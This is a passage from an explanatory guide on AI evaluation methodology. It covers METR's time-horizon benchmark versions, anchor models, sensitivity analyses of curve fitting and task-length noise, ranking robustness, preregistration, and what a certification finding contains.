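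| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59 to 252) | Not re-estimated | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

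Most of the new estimates are within the old intervals. The exception in this table is the 1106 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate under version 1.0 and 2.3 times under version 1.1.

Agreement within these intervals is a fairly weak test. The intervals allow for the possibility that METR had drawn an entirely different set of tasks, but the two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should be closer together than the intervals imply.

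#### Anchor models

An *anchor model* is one that an evaluator measures under both the old and the new version of a benchmark. Comparing its two scores shows how much a score can change because of the version alone. METR has 14 anchor models for Time Horizon 1.1, out of 33 models with older estimates.

Without an anchor, readers can easily misread the difference between two models. If a table listed GPT-5's newer estimate of 214 minutes beside Claude Sonnet 4.5's only estimate in the table above, 122 minutes, GPT-5's horizon would appear 75% longer. Under version 1.0, which covers both models, it was 13% longer.

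The anchors also show that no single conversion factor would work, because their estimates changed by amounts ranging from a 57% fall to a 55% rise. The three models in the table with old estimates closest to Claude Sonnet 4.5's are o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and their estimates rose by 18% to 55%. Applying those percentages would put Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 144 and 189 minutes. METR left the cell blank, which is more honest than filling it with a converted figure.

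Besides the models that were no longer available, METR left out some that had been far from the frontier when they were released, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, that would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR ran one version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-32k-0314) and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but it used the old harness. Those two estimates are useful for comparing results across the change of tasks, though the conditions were not quite the same as for the rest of version 1.1. Other evaluators could also test models on a planned new version of a benchmark before the models are withdrawn.

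Even careful publishers can omit a version label. An explanatory answer on METR's page of estimates uses the example of GPT-5, giving its time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure matches version 1.0, but the page's current version at the time was 1.1, which had put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

### Separating the new tasks from the new harness

When an evaluator changes two things at once, comparing the old and new scores cannot show how much each change contributed. METR separated the two effects for three models by running both suites on both harnesses. The estimates are again in minutes.

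| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

(METR's main table gives o3's final estimate as 121 minutes. The two-minute difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

o3's horizon rose by 25 minutes in total, from 94 to 119. On the old tasks, switching to Inspect lowered it by 17%. On the new tasks, the same switch raised it by 3%. The effect of the harness therefore depended on the task suite, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

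Because of this interaction, we cannot neatly divide the 25-minute rise between the two changes. If we switch the harness first, the harness accounts for a fall of 16 minutes and the new tasks for a rise of 41. If we switch the tasks first, the tasks account for a rise of 22 minutes and the harness for 3 more.

Chance may explain some of this pattern. The intervals for o3's four estimates overlap heavily, but they mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, so they are too wide for comparing two harnesses on the same tasks. METR's task-by-task test on the old suite, which favored Vivaria for o3 and GPT-4o, is more informative. METR does not report a similar test for the new suite, only that the horizons were very close. The evidence that the harness affected results on the old tasks is therefore good, but the evidence that it stopped affecting them on the new tasks is weaker.

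METR does not explain the interaction. Perhaps the old scaffold and prompts helped agents cope with confusing tasks. METR removed some of those tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, which would have left less confusion for the scaffold to help with.

The results for individual tasks do not point to a single cause either. Across the five models METR tested on the old suite, 51 tasks had higher average success rates under Vivaria and 31 under Inspect. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic pattern.

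METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes between versions. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for o3 on the new tasks support this. The GPT-4o result is less clear, because changing either the harness or the tasks alone lowered its horizon from about 9 minutes to 6.

An evaluator without the time or money to run every combination on every model could change the harness in one release and the tasks in the next or, as METR did, test all four combinations on a few anchor models. The anchors should range from weak to strong, because the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone would have suggested that neither change mattered.

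### How the new version changed the trend

METR also uses time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is improving. It plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and calculates the *doubling time*, or how long the horizon takes to double. The table shows the January estimates in days, with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
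|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

#### The joined trend

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so version 1.1 alone cannot show the trend since 2019. METR therefore combined the old estimates for these three models with the new estimates for later ones. Its chart marks the three points in the colors of both versions, so readers can see that they are old estimates.

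The joined trend has almost exactly the same doubling time as the old one, about 196 days, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both calculations use the same three earliest points, and points at the end of a line strongly influence its slope.

By a rough calculation, the missing measurements might shorten the estimated doubling time from 196 days to about 183. Seven years contain about 13 doublings of 196 days. If the early models' horizons had halved on the new tasks, much as those of the two GPT-4 versions fell, there would be about 14 doublings in the same period. The shorter doubling time would still be well within the original confidence interval, so joining the two versions is reasonable for describing the long-run trend, but it would be a poor way to detect a small change in speed.

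#### From 165 days to 131

The trend since 2023 can be calculated without old estimates, and it differs between the versions. The doubling time fell from 165 days in the old version to 131 in the new one, a 21% reduction, which makes growth about 26% faster (165/131 = 1.26). METR describes progress as "20% more rapid", which is closer to the reduction in doubling time than to the increase in speed. The old trend multiplied the time horizon by about 4.6 per year, and the new one by about 6.9.

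Estimates fell for older models and rose for most of the recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 54 times as long as that of the 0314 version of GPT-4 under version 1.0 and about 91 times as long under version 1.1, although neither model had changed. METR's two trends also include slightly different sets of models, which may account for some of the difference in doubling time.

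The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval, which starts at 129 days. METR points out that this interval, too, assumes an entirely new set of tasks. Because the suites overlap substantially, METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution and that the two versions therefore measure slightly different quantities.

The definition of a time horizon makes this easier to see. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write a model's success curve as

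p(t) = the average chance of success on tasks from distribution D that take a human time t.

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = 0.5. It depends on the model and on D, the kind of tasks the evaluator chooses from.

Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that each take a person an hour, and a model solves ten. Its success rate at that length is 50%, so its time horizon is one hour. The evaluator then adds ten more one-hour tasks, and the model solves eight. It has now solved 18 out of 30, or 60%, so its estimated success rate now falls to 50% at a longer task length, and its time horizon increases even though the model hasn't changed.

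METR attributes the shift to updating its tasks without rigid selection criteria. Criteria set in advance, such as a fixed share of tasks for each length and subject, would have made the versions more alike. But METR also wanted harder tasks and fewer faulty ones, and it considers the overall improvement worth a slight change in what the suite measures.

Readers can easily mistake a new benchmark version for evidence that AI progress has changed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* called faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the update. It put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months, or roughly threefold a year. However, the seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. Version 1.0's trend since 2024, a doubling every 109 days, already implied tenfold growth a year. Much of the contrast therefore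 comes from comparing different periods.

### Keeping and republishing old results

METR's page offers both versions, with 1.0 labeled by its original date, so someone who finds an old figure in a news article can look up its source. The page's log lists new models and corrections but omits the January change to version 1.1, which readers have to learn about from the version labels and the announcement they link to.

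Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines its own results with those of other organizations. It stores the two kinds in separate tables and gives a source and link for each external result. The public question file for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has a date in its name, February 28, 2025. A date works well as a version label, although it doesn't show how much has changed since the previous version.

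If a source has several versions, a link to it may not show which one a score came from. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's estimates, but its description of the method does not give their version. The description lists about eight runs per task and the scaffold from the original study, whereas METR now describes six runs and several possible scaffolds. A reader could reasonably assume that all the numbers came from version 1.0. Anyone who republishes a score should include its version and date.

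### METR's November 2026 report

In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to Time Horizon 1.1. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, so the newest model's estimate lacked the greater precision that version 1.1 had brought for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost all of it.

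In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model on the old plot. METR's page still labeled version 1.1 "Current" in September. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis in October covered 26 models on the version 1.1 tasks.

METR's current results are in its report of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, who conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review and describes an updated time-horizon plot. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more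 open-ended ones. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding.

Some of the additional tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When staff judge the work, a version label should also identify the instructions they used and ideally who they were, because a later group might score more generously and make the models appear to have improved.

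Both the tasks and the models have changed since the old plot, so the new one can't be read as a simple continuation of it. If a newer model has a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, for example, the new tasks may account for part of the difference. To find out how much comes from better models, a reader would need results for anchor models on both sets of tasks.

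## Sensitivity analysis of the analyst's choices

Two people can analyze the same run records without mistakes and still get different results, because the data do not determine every decision in an analysis. A *sensitivity analysis* recomputes a result under other reasonable decisions to see how much it changes. Confidence intervals usually do not include this variation. For example, METR's intervals show how much a time horizon might change with a different sample of tasks, but METR calculates them with one type of curve and one human completion time for each task.

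The analyst first lists the choices that a competent colleague might have made differently, such as which curve to fit, which tasks to include and how to weight them. They then repeat the analysis with each alternative and publish every result, including those furthest from the original. They should also name the choices they did not test, or readers may assume that the results cover them all.

Only defensible choices belong in the spread. If an alternative reveals a mistake in the original analysis, the analyst should correct the mistake.

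### One choice at a time or every combination

The simplest approach is to change one choice at a time and hold the others fixed. This takes few runs and shows which choice changed the result, but it doesn't show what happens when several choices change together.

Suppose an analysis gives a result of 100 minutes. Leaving out some doubtful tasks lowers it to 80, and so does fitting a different curve. If the two effects multiply, making both changes gives 64 minutes. But if both changes work by reducing the influence of the same few tasks, the result might stay at 80.

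The alternative to changing one choice at a time is to try every combination, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. In its March 2026 analysis, METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve, a smaller set of tasks, two adjustments to the human task times and two minor changes. Changing these one at a time takes 17 calculations per model, including the original, while trying every combination would take 288 (12 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2).

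Some of those combinations would make little sense. If 200 of the 288 gave a horizon under ten hours, that would not mean a 69% chance that the true horizon is under ten hours, because the analyst could change the percentage just by adding more curves of one kind.

### METR's curve

METR assumes that an AI model with a 50% time horizon of *h* succeeds on a task of human length *t* with probability

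p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The number β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Rearranging it gives the task length at which the model should succeed with any chosen probability *p*:

(t/h)^β = 1/p − 1

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon depends on the slope because 1/p − 1 is 0.25. For the 50% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the slope has no effect. The table shows two invented models that both have an *h* of 720 minutes (12 hours).

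| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 720 minutes | 720 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 71 minutes | 127 minutes |
| Predicted success on a 15-minute task | 91% | 96% |
| Predicted success on a one-minute task | 98.1% | 99.5% |

The two curves have the same 50% horizon, but the steeper curve's 80% horizon is 78% longer. In a real analysis, METR estimates *h* and β together from the same runs, so a decision that changes the slope usually changes both horizons.

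METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. This method heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve predicted success with probability *p*, the penalty for a failure is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.7 when *p* is 50% and 6.9 when *p* is 99.9%. One failure at 99.9% therefore affects the fit as much as ten failures at 50%.

### The regularization mistake

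Until March 3, 2026, METR's code also included the penalty term that made every curve too shallow. It chose *h* and β to maximize

C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the runs, and C was 10. Analysts often add such a term, called *regularization*, to stop a fit from following noise. This one pulled the slope toward zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success. METR had no good reason to expect that.

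The effect of a flatter curve depended on how capable the model was. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data constrain the curve mainly at those shorter lengths, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. This made strong models' 50% horizons too long. Weak models' 50% horizons were too short, and 80% horizons were generally too short for all models.

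Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time. In February, *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) recorded METR's estimate for it as 870 minutes. After the correction, the estimate was 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes), 17% lower.

### What METR tested in March

Finding one mistake led METR to look for other parts of the analysis that might be affecting the results. It mostly changed one choice at a time and published this summary of the effects.

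| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve or fitting method | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models | Small |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% is possible |
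| Using only the private tasks | Usually within 5% to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Dropping the family weights, or dropping the shortest tasks | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Most of the changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so the published estimates were probably more likely to be too high than too low, as far as these choices go.

#### Other curves

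The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. The fitting method penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, so these failures make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the edited results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Of the models METR examined, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial fall in its 50% horizon.

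The 11 alternatives deal with this problem in different ways. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another gives all AI models the same slope. Others use curves that approach 100% more slowly, or measure the fit by squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes less. Four assume no particular formula and base the curve's shape on the data, for example by taking a rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length.

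For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest 50% time horizon estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% estimates by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other models varied less. METR did not spend long on each method and warns that some may contain mistakes.

The choice of curve seems to affect comparisons between models less than it affects the horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and also fitted an exponential curve. The two curves gave similar horizons and closely matching rankings of the AI models.

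#### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

A flexible curve can fit the data well and still predict badly. METR therefore tested each method with *leave-one-family-out* error. For each AI model, it removed one family of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the success rates on the removed tasks. It repeated this for every family and averaged the errors. Removing single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the curve would still have been fitted to similar tasks.

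The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both of METR's error measures. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the published estimate.

Several other methods, including the original logistic curve, predicted about equally well. The test is therefore decent evidence for a shared slope, but it can't determine how long Opus 4.6's horizon is, because it averages errors over all task lengths, while a strong model's 50% horizon depends mostly on the few longest tasks.

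#### Noise in the task lengths

The curve treats human task times as exact. METR checked how noisy they are by comparing different people's times on the same task, and early estimates with times people later achieved. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example in which METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

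This noise tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models rather than average out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on a test are more likely to have been lucky. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

The simpler of the two corrections METR tried treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain these models' long horizons.

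The other correction, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), works backward from the effect of extra noise:

1. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, creating 200 noisier versions of the data at each of several noise levels.
2. It fitted the curve to every version.
3. It estimated how the horizon changes with the amount of added noise, λ, using the formula (horizon with added noise) / (observed horizon) = e^(bλ).
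4. It set λ to −1, which stands for removing the noise already in the data.

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This means adding as much noise as the data already contained raised the fitted horizon by about 57%, since 1/1.57 is 0.64. But individual simulations varied widely, with the middle 95% ranging from no change to an increase of 150%.

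The method also assumes that the pattern continues at noise levels lower than those in the task data, where no observations are possible. METR considers neither correction conclusive and calls noise in task lengths the aspect it is least confident about. The correction made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

#### Private tasks only

An analyst worried that models have trained on published tasks might reasonably use only the secret ones. When METR did this, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

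Almost all of the change came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this type of task, in which an agent tries to make something perform as well as possible. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

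### How the changes combine

METR tried some combinations for Opus 4.6. The table shows the model's 50% time horizon after the noise correction, for four curves and both sets of tasks.

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

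These results are much closer together than a one-at-a-time analysis would suggest. Used alone, the shared slope lowers the horizon by about 30% and the noise correction lowers it by 36%. Using both gives 7 hours 51 minutes, not the roughly 5 hours 20 minutes expected if the effects multiplied, because the noise correction changes the shared-slope estimate by only 6%. The two changes seem largely to correct the same distortion.

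The effect of using only private tasks overlaps less with that of the noise correction. Multiplying the two separate effects would give an estimate of about 4 hours 35 minutes, but making both changes together gives 5 hours 20 minutes. This is still less than half the published estimate, whereas no single change gives an estimate below about seven hours.

METR also tried the noise correction with LOESS, a method that fits short lines to neighboring data points. In some simulations the fitted curve never fell to 50%, so those simulations produced no horizon. Publishing a failure like this is better than leaving the method out, because others who might try it can learn about the problem first.

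### Why the strongest models' estimates move most

An analyst needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to locate it precisely. None of METR's tasks in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, and few take more than eight. The data largely determine where the curve crosses 50% for a model with a one-hour horizon, but for a model with a 12-hour horizon, the crossing depends much more on the curve shape the analyst assumes and on how the curve fits much shorter tasks.

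METR still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Its confidence intervals, which come from resampling the tasks, often extend by a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than the factor of 1.5 between curves. In the private-task result, removing 34 of the 228 tasks also moved the model's horizon more than any alternative curve did.

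METR says that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside these intervals. The single changes do, but two of the combinations in the table above give estimates of 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the lower bound of 5.3 hours. Staying inside such a wide interval is not a demanding test anyway.

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite also had a shortage of suitable tasks, with only 14 that take people between one and four hours, the range of the leading models' horizons during 2025. One of the measure's creators at METR wrote that he could not tell whether the true value for Claude Opus 4.5, originally estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

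#### Doubling times move less

The rate of progress is less sensitive to the analyst's choices than the horizons are. If a choice doubles every model's horizon, the doubling time stays the same. A choice that affects only the newest models changes the doubling time, but not by much. Suppose horizons doubled eight times over some period, and a different analysis cuts the newest model's horizon by 40%. A trend drawn between the oldest and newest models would then have 7.26 doublings instead of eight, so its doubling time would be 10% longer.

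*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found the same pattern when testing the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the task times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

### A ranking that depended on a merging rule

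Rankings can be sensitive to choices that analysts don't realize they are making. In September 2026, Sarkar published an audit of his own ranking of eight open model variants. Each model listed the structural elements of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, and Sarkar ranked the models by how consistent their lists were across runs. The score for two runs was the number of elements in both lists divided by the number in either.

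Sarkar collected the data in several rounds, so some models were tested on the same prompt more than once. One reasonable rule for choosing which results to use is to take those from the round with the larger budget. Another is to take the earliest results and add later ones only for prompts not yet covered. Switching from the first rule to the second changed the scores of four of the eight models, and three models changed rank. The share of model-prompt pairs with perfectly consistent results fell by 7 percentage points, from 35 to 26 of 127.

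In an earlier version of this comparison, only one model's score changed because Sarkar had replaced a single row instead of applying the second rule to the whole table. He recommends that researchers state which merging rule they used and run such comparisons rather than just asserting that a result is robust.

Sarkar also tested the ranking with a bootstrap, resampling the prompts 10,000 times and rescoring and re-ranking the models each time. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the usable samples, and the next one stayed seventh in 86%. The top two each kept their places in 68% of samples, and the four in the middle in only 27% to 48%. The ranking is therefore reliable about which model is worst but not about which is best, and the model in first place had results for just three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up.

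Another result depended on how a tolerance was defined. Sarkar measured how many runs it took for a model's average number of elements to settle within a tolerance of 0.05. The documentation described this as 5% of the average, but the code used 0.05 of an element. Of 98 cases, 80 settled before the last run under the documented definition, compared with 50 under the definition in the code.

He had saved 293 raw outputs, so he could recheck all of these choices without calling a model. His software gave up on any request after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, which may be why he had originally reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Checking this required new runs, but the provider had retired the models by the time he investigated, so he withdrew the claim without establishing the cause. Four of the eight ranked models had also become unavailable within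 ten weeks of the measurements.

### Choices nobody tried

A narrow spread of results may only mean that the analyst tried similar alternatives. METR's March analysis used records of finished runs, so it could not test decisions made before or during the runs, such as the scaffold or the limit on how much text an agent may produce. Testing those decisions requires running the models again.

METR also listed several changes it considered reasonable but had not made. They included modeling a task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes humans, switching to a fully Bayesian analysis, and accounting for people who failed to complete a task. Because METR publishes its data, outsiders have been able to try all three, and their results went beyond METR's spread in some important ways.

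#### Failed human attempts

METR bases its measured task times on successful attempts only, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* gives the example of two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100. Their measured times would be about the same, presumably because hardly anyone persists long enough to record the longer times.

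METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but acknowledged that including them would lengthen the task times. When ErnestScribbler included them, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This rise is a reason to doubt that the published estimates were too high. A reader of the March analysis could easily have concluded that they were, since most of METR's own alternatives had lowered recent models' horizons.

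#### Tasks of the same length but different difficulty

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, built a Bayesian model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then refer to an AI's chance of solving either a task of middling difficulty or a task picked at random. Suppose three tasks each take a person an hour, and an AI's chances of solving them are 99%, 80% and 10%. The AI has an 80% chance on the middle task but only a 63% chance on a task picked at random.

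For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Moss calculated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random task, and argued that the second figure matters in practice. METR researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model. For recent leading models, its 80% horizons for random tasks were about twice as long as METR's.

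The statistician suggested that Moss's model might be fitting noise in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. That seems likely to explain at least part of the gap. Still, two careful analysts using the same general approach got answers on opposite sides of METR's, and one was shorter by a factor of nearly 20. The factor of two between curves in METR's March analysis did not indicate that estimates of 80% horizons could differ this much.

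#### A shared flexible curve

METR had also tried fitting a flexible curve, called a spline, to each AI model separately, but these splines did not predict better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a single spline shape to all the models together. On task families left out of the fit, it did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures of prediction error, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

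The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that the longer tasks in this range are hardly more difficult for AI than the shorter ones. The estimates therefore changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves were almost the same as the old ones. METR had concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the end of the task range, and looking at that model would not have revealed this problem.

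Outsiders who re-analyze an evaluation can only use what the evaluator releases. ErnestScribbler, for example, suspects that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could bias even the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. Outsiders also choose which alternative analyses to publish, and a surprising result attracts more readers than a confirmation.

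### Selective reporting

An analyst could try twenty alternative analyses and publish only the five that agree with the original result. Readers would see a reassuringly narrow spread and not know about the other fifteen. An analyst may do this without intending to deceive, by looking harder for mistakes in the analyses that give unwelcome answers.

*Preregistration* makes it harder to choose analyses that favor a particular result. The researchers publish their main analysis and planned sensitivity checks before they see the results, so readers can compare the plan with the final report. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) preregistered a comparison of systems that forecast the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. The researchers had filled in missing hours in some zones, so they committed in advance to repeating the tests on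 the six zones without filled hours. They fixed that list before any of the new systems had made a forecast, so they could not have picked the zones that favored one system.

The researchers also calculated in advance the smallest difference in error they could reliably detect. It was about 3 percentage points with the 14 starting dates in their newest data, and about 0.4 percentage points with 361 dates from the previous year. Publishing these figures first made it harder to present a null result from the small sample as evidence of no difference.

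METR did not preregister its March alternatives, but there is little sign of selective reporting, since most of them made its headline figures look too high. Its public analysis code also partly serves the purpose of a preregistration, because METR applies the same method to each new model and changes to the code are visible. METR has more discretion over whether to publish an estimate. It does so when a model is public and it has a figure it "can stand behind", and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

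Preregistration covers only the choices researchers thought of. METR noticed the regularization mistake after publishing many estimates, and a preregistered analysis with the same code would have contained it too. Researchers should be free to add checks later, as long as they label them as additions.

### Whether the measure means what readers think

Readers can misunderstand what an analysis measures even when every version of it gives similar results. METR's alternative analyses all use tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Fitting a different curve to the software tasks could not have revealed this difference.

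Equal ratios between horizons may not mean equal progress either. On the logarithmic scale of METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If Nguyen and Fithian's curve is right, the first improvement was much easier, because difficulty hardly rises over most of that range. They call this a problem of *comparability* and suggest plotting estimated difficulty against human time so that readers can see where a longer horizon reflects a real gain in ability. They also warn that the relationship between difficulty and human time could change again when evaluators add longer tasks.

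The definition of a time horizon is also a choice. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that people also fail some of METR's tasks, and fail long ones more often. It defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR hired. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. A sensitivity analysis can report both figures, but which one matters depends on whether the reader wants to compare AI with people or know how often it succeeds.

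## What a certification finding claims and what supports it

A *certification finding* is a ruling on whether a specified AI system meets stated requirements. It gives the yes or no that people usually need when deciding whether to release, buy or insure a system. A score cannot settle that question alone, even if several laboratories reproduce it, because someone also has to decide what the system must achieve and how to treat borderline results. A careful evaluation can also produce a wide range of results. METR's calculations for Claude Opus 4.6 gave 50% time horizons from about 5 to 12 hours, depending on the analyst's choices.

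### The parts of a finding

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to convert claims from one data format to another and asks a certifier for a finding. The table shows the seven parts of the finding, with invented values.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Specified system | Conversion agent 3.2, with a dated model snapshot, its scaffold, tools and settings |
| Stated requirements | Converts at least 95% of claims correctly, and cannot write to the payments database |
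| Scope | Car-insurance claims in English, with a clerk approving each batch |
| Evidence | 1,940 of 2,000 test claims converted correctly (97%), and an inspection of the agent's access rights |
| Decision rule | Pass on accuracy only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 95% |
| Responsible body | A named certifier that did not build or sell the agent |
| Period of validity | One year, or until the model, the tools or the clerk's role changes |

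The confidence interval runs from about 96.3% to 97.7%, so the agent passes on accuracy. If the certifier left out the scope, readers might assume the agent could also handle home-insurance claims in Spanish. If it left out the decision rule, another certifier could reach the opposite ruling from the same test results. The requirement about the payments database needs evidence from outside the benchmark, since an agent could convert every claim correctly and still have permission to change payments.

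Sometimes the evidence supports neither a pass nor a fail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid outcome. Otherwise, a company could avoid failing by withholding information.

### Scores, test reports and audit opinions

The agent's *benchmark score* is 97%. The insurer can use it to compare agents, but whether 97% is good enough depends on how much the failures in the other 3% would cost.

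A *test report* is a laboratory's record of what it tested, how, and what it found. It covers only the items tested. The laboratory might add that the results meet the 95% requirement, but it would not normally vouch for next month's version of the agent or check that a clerk still approves each batch.

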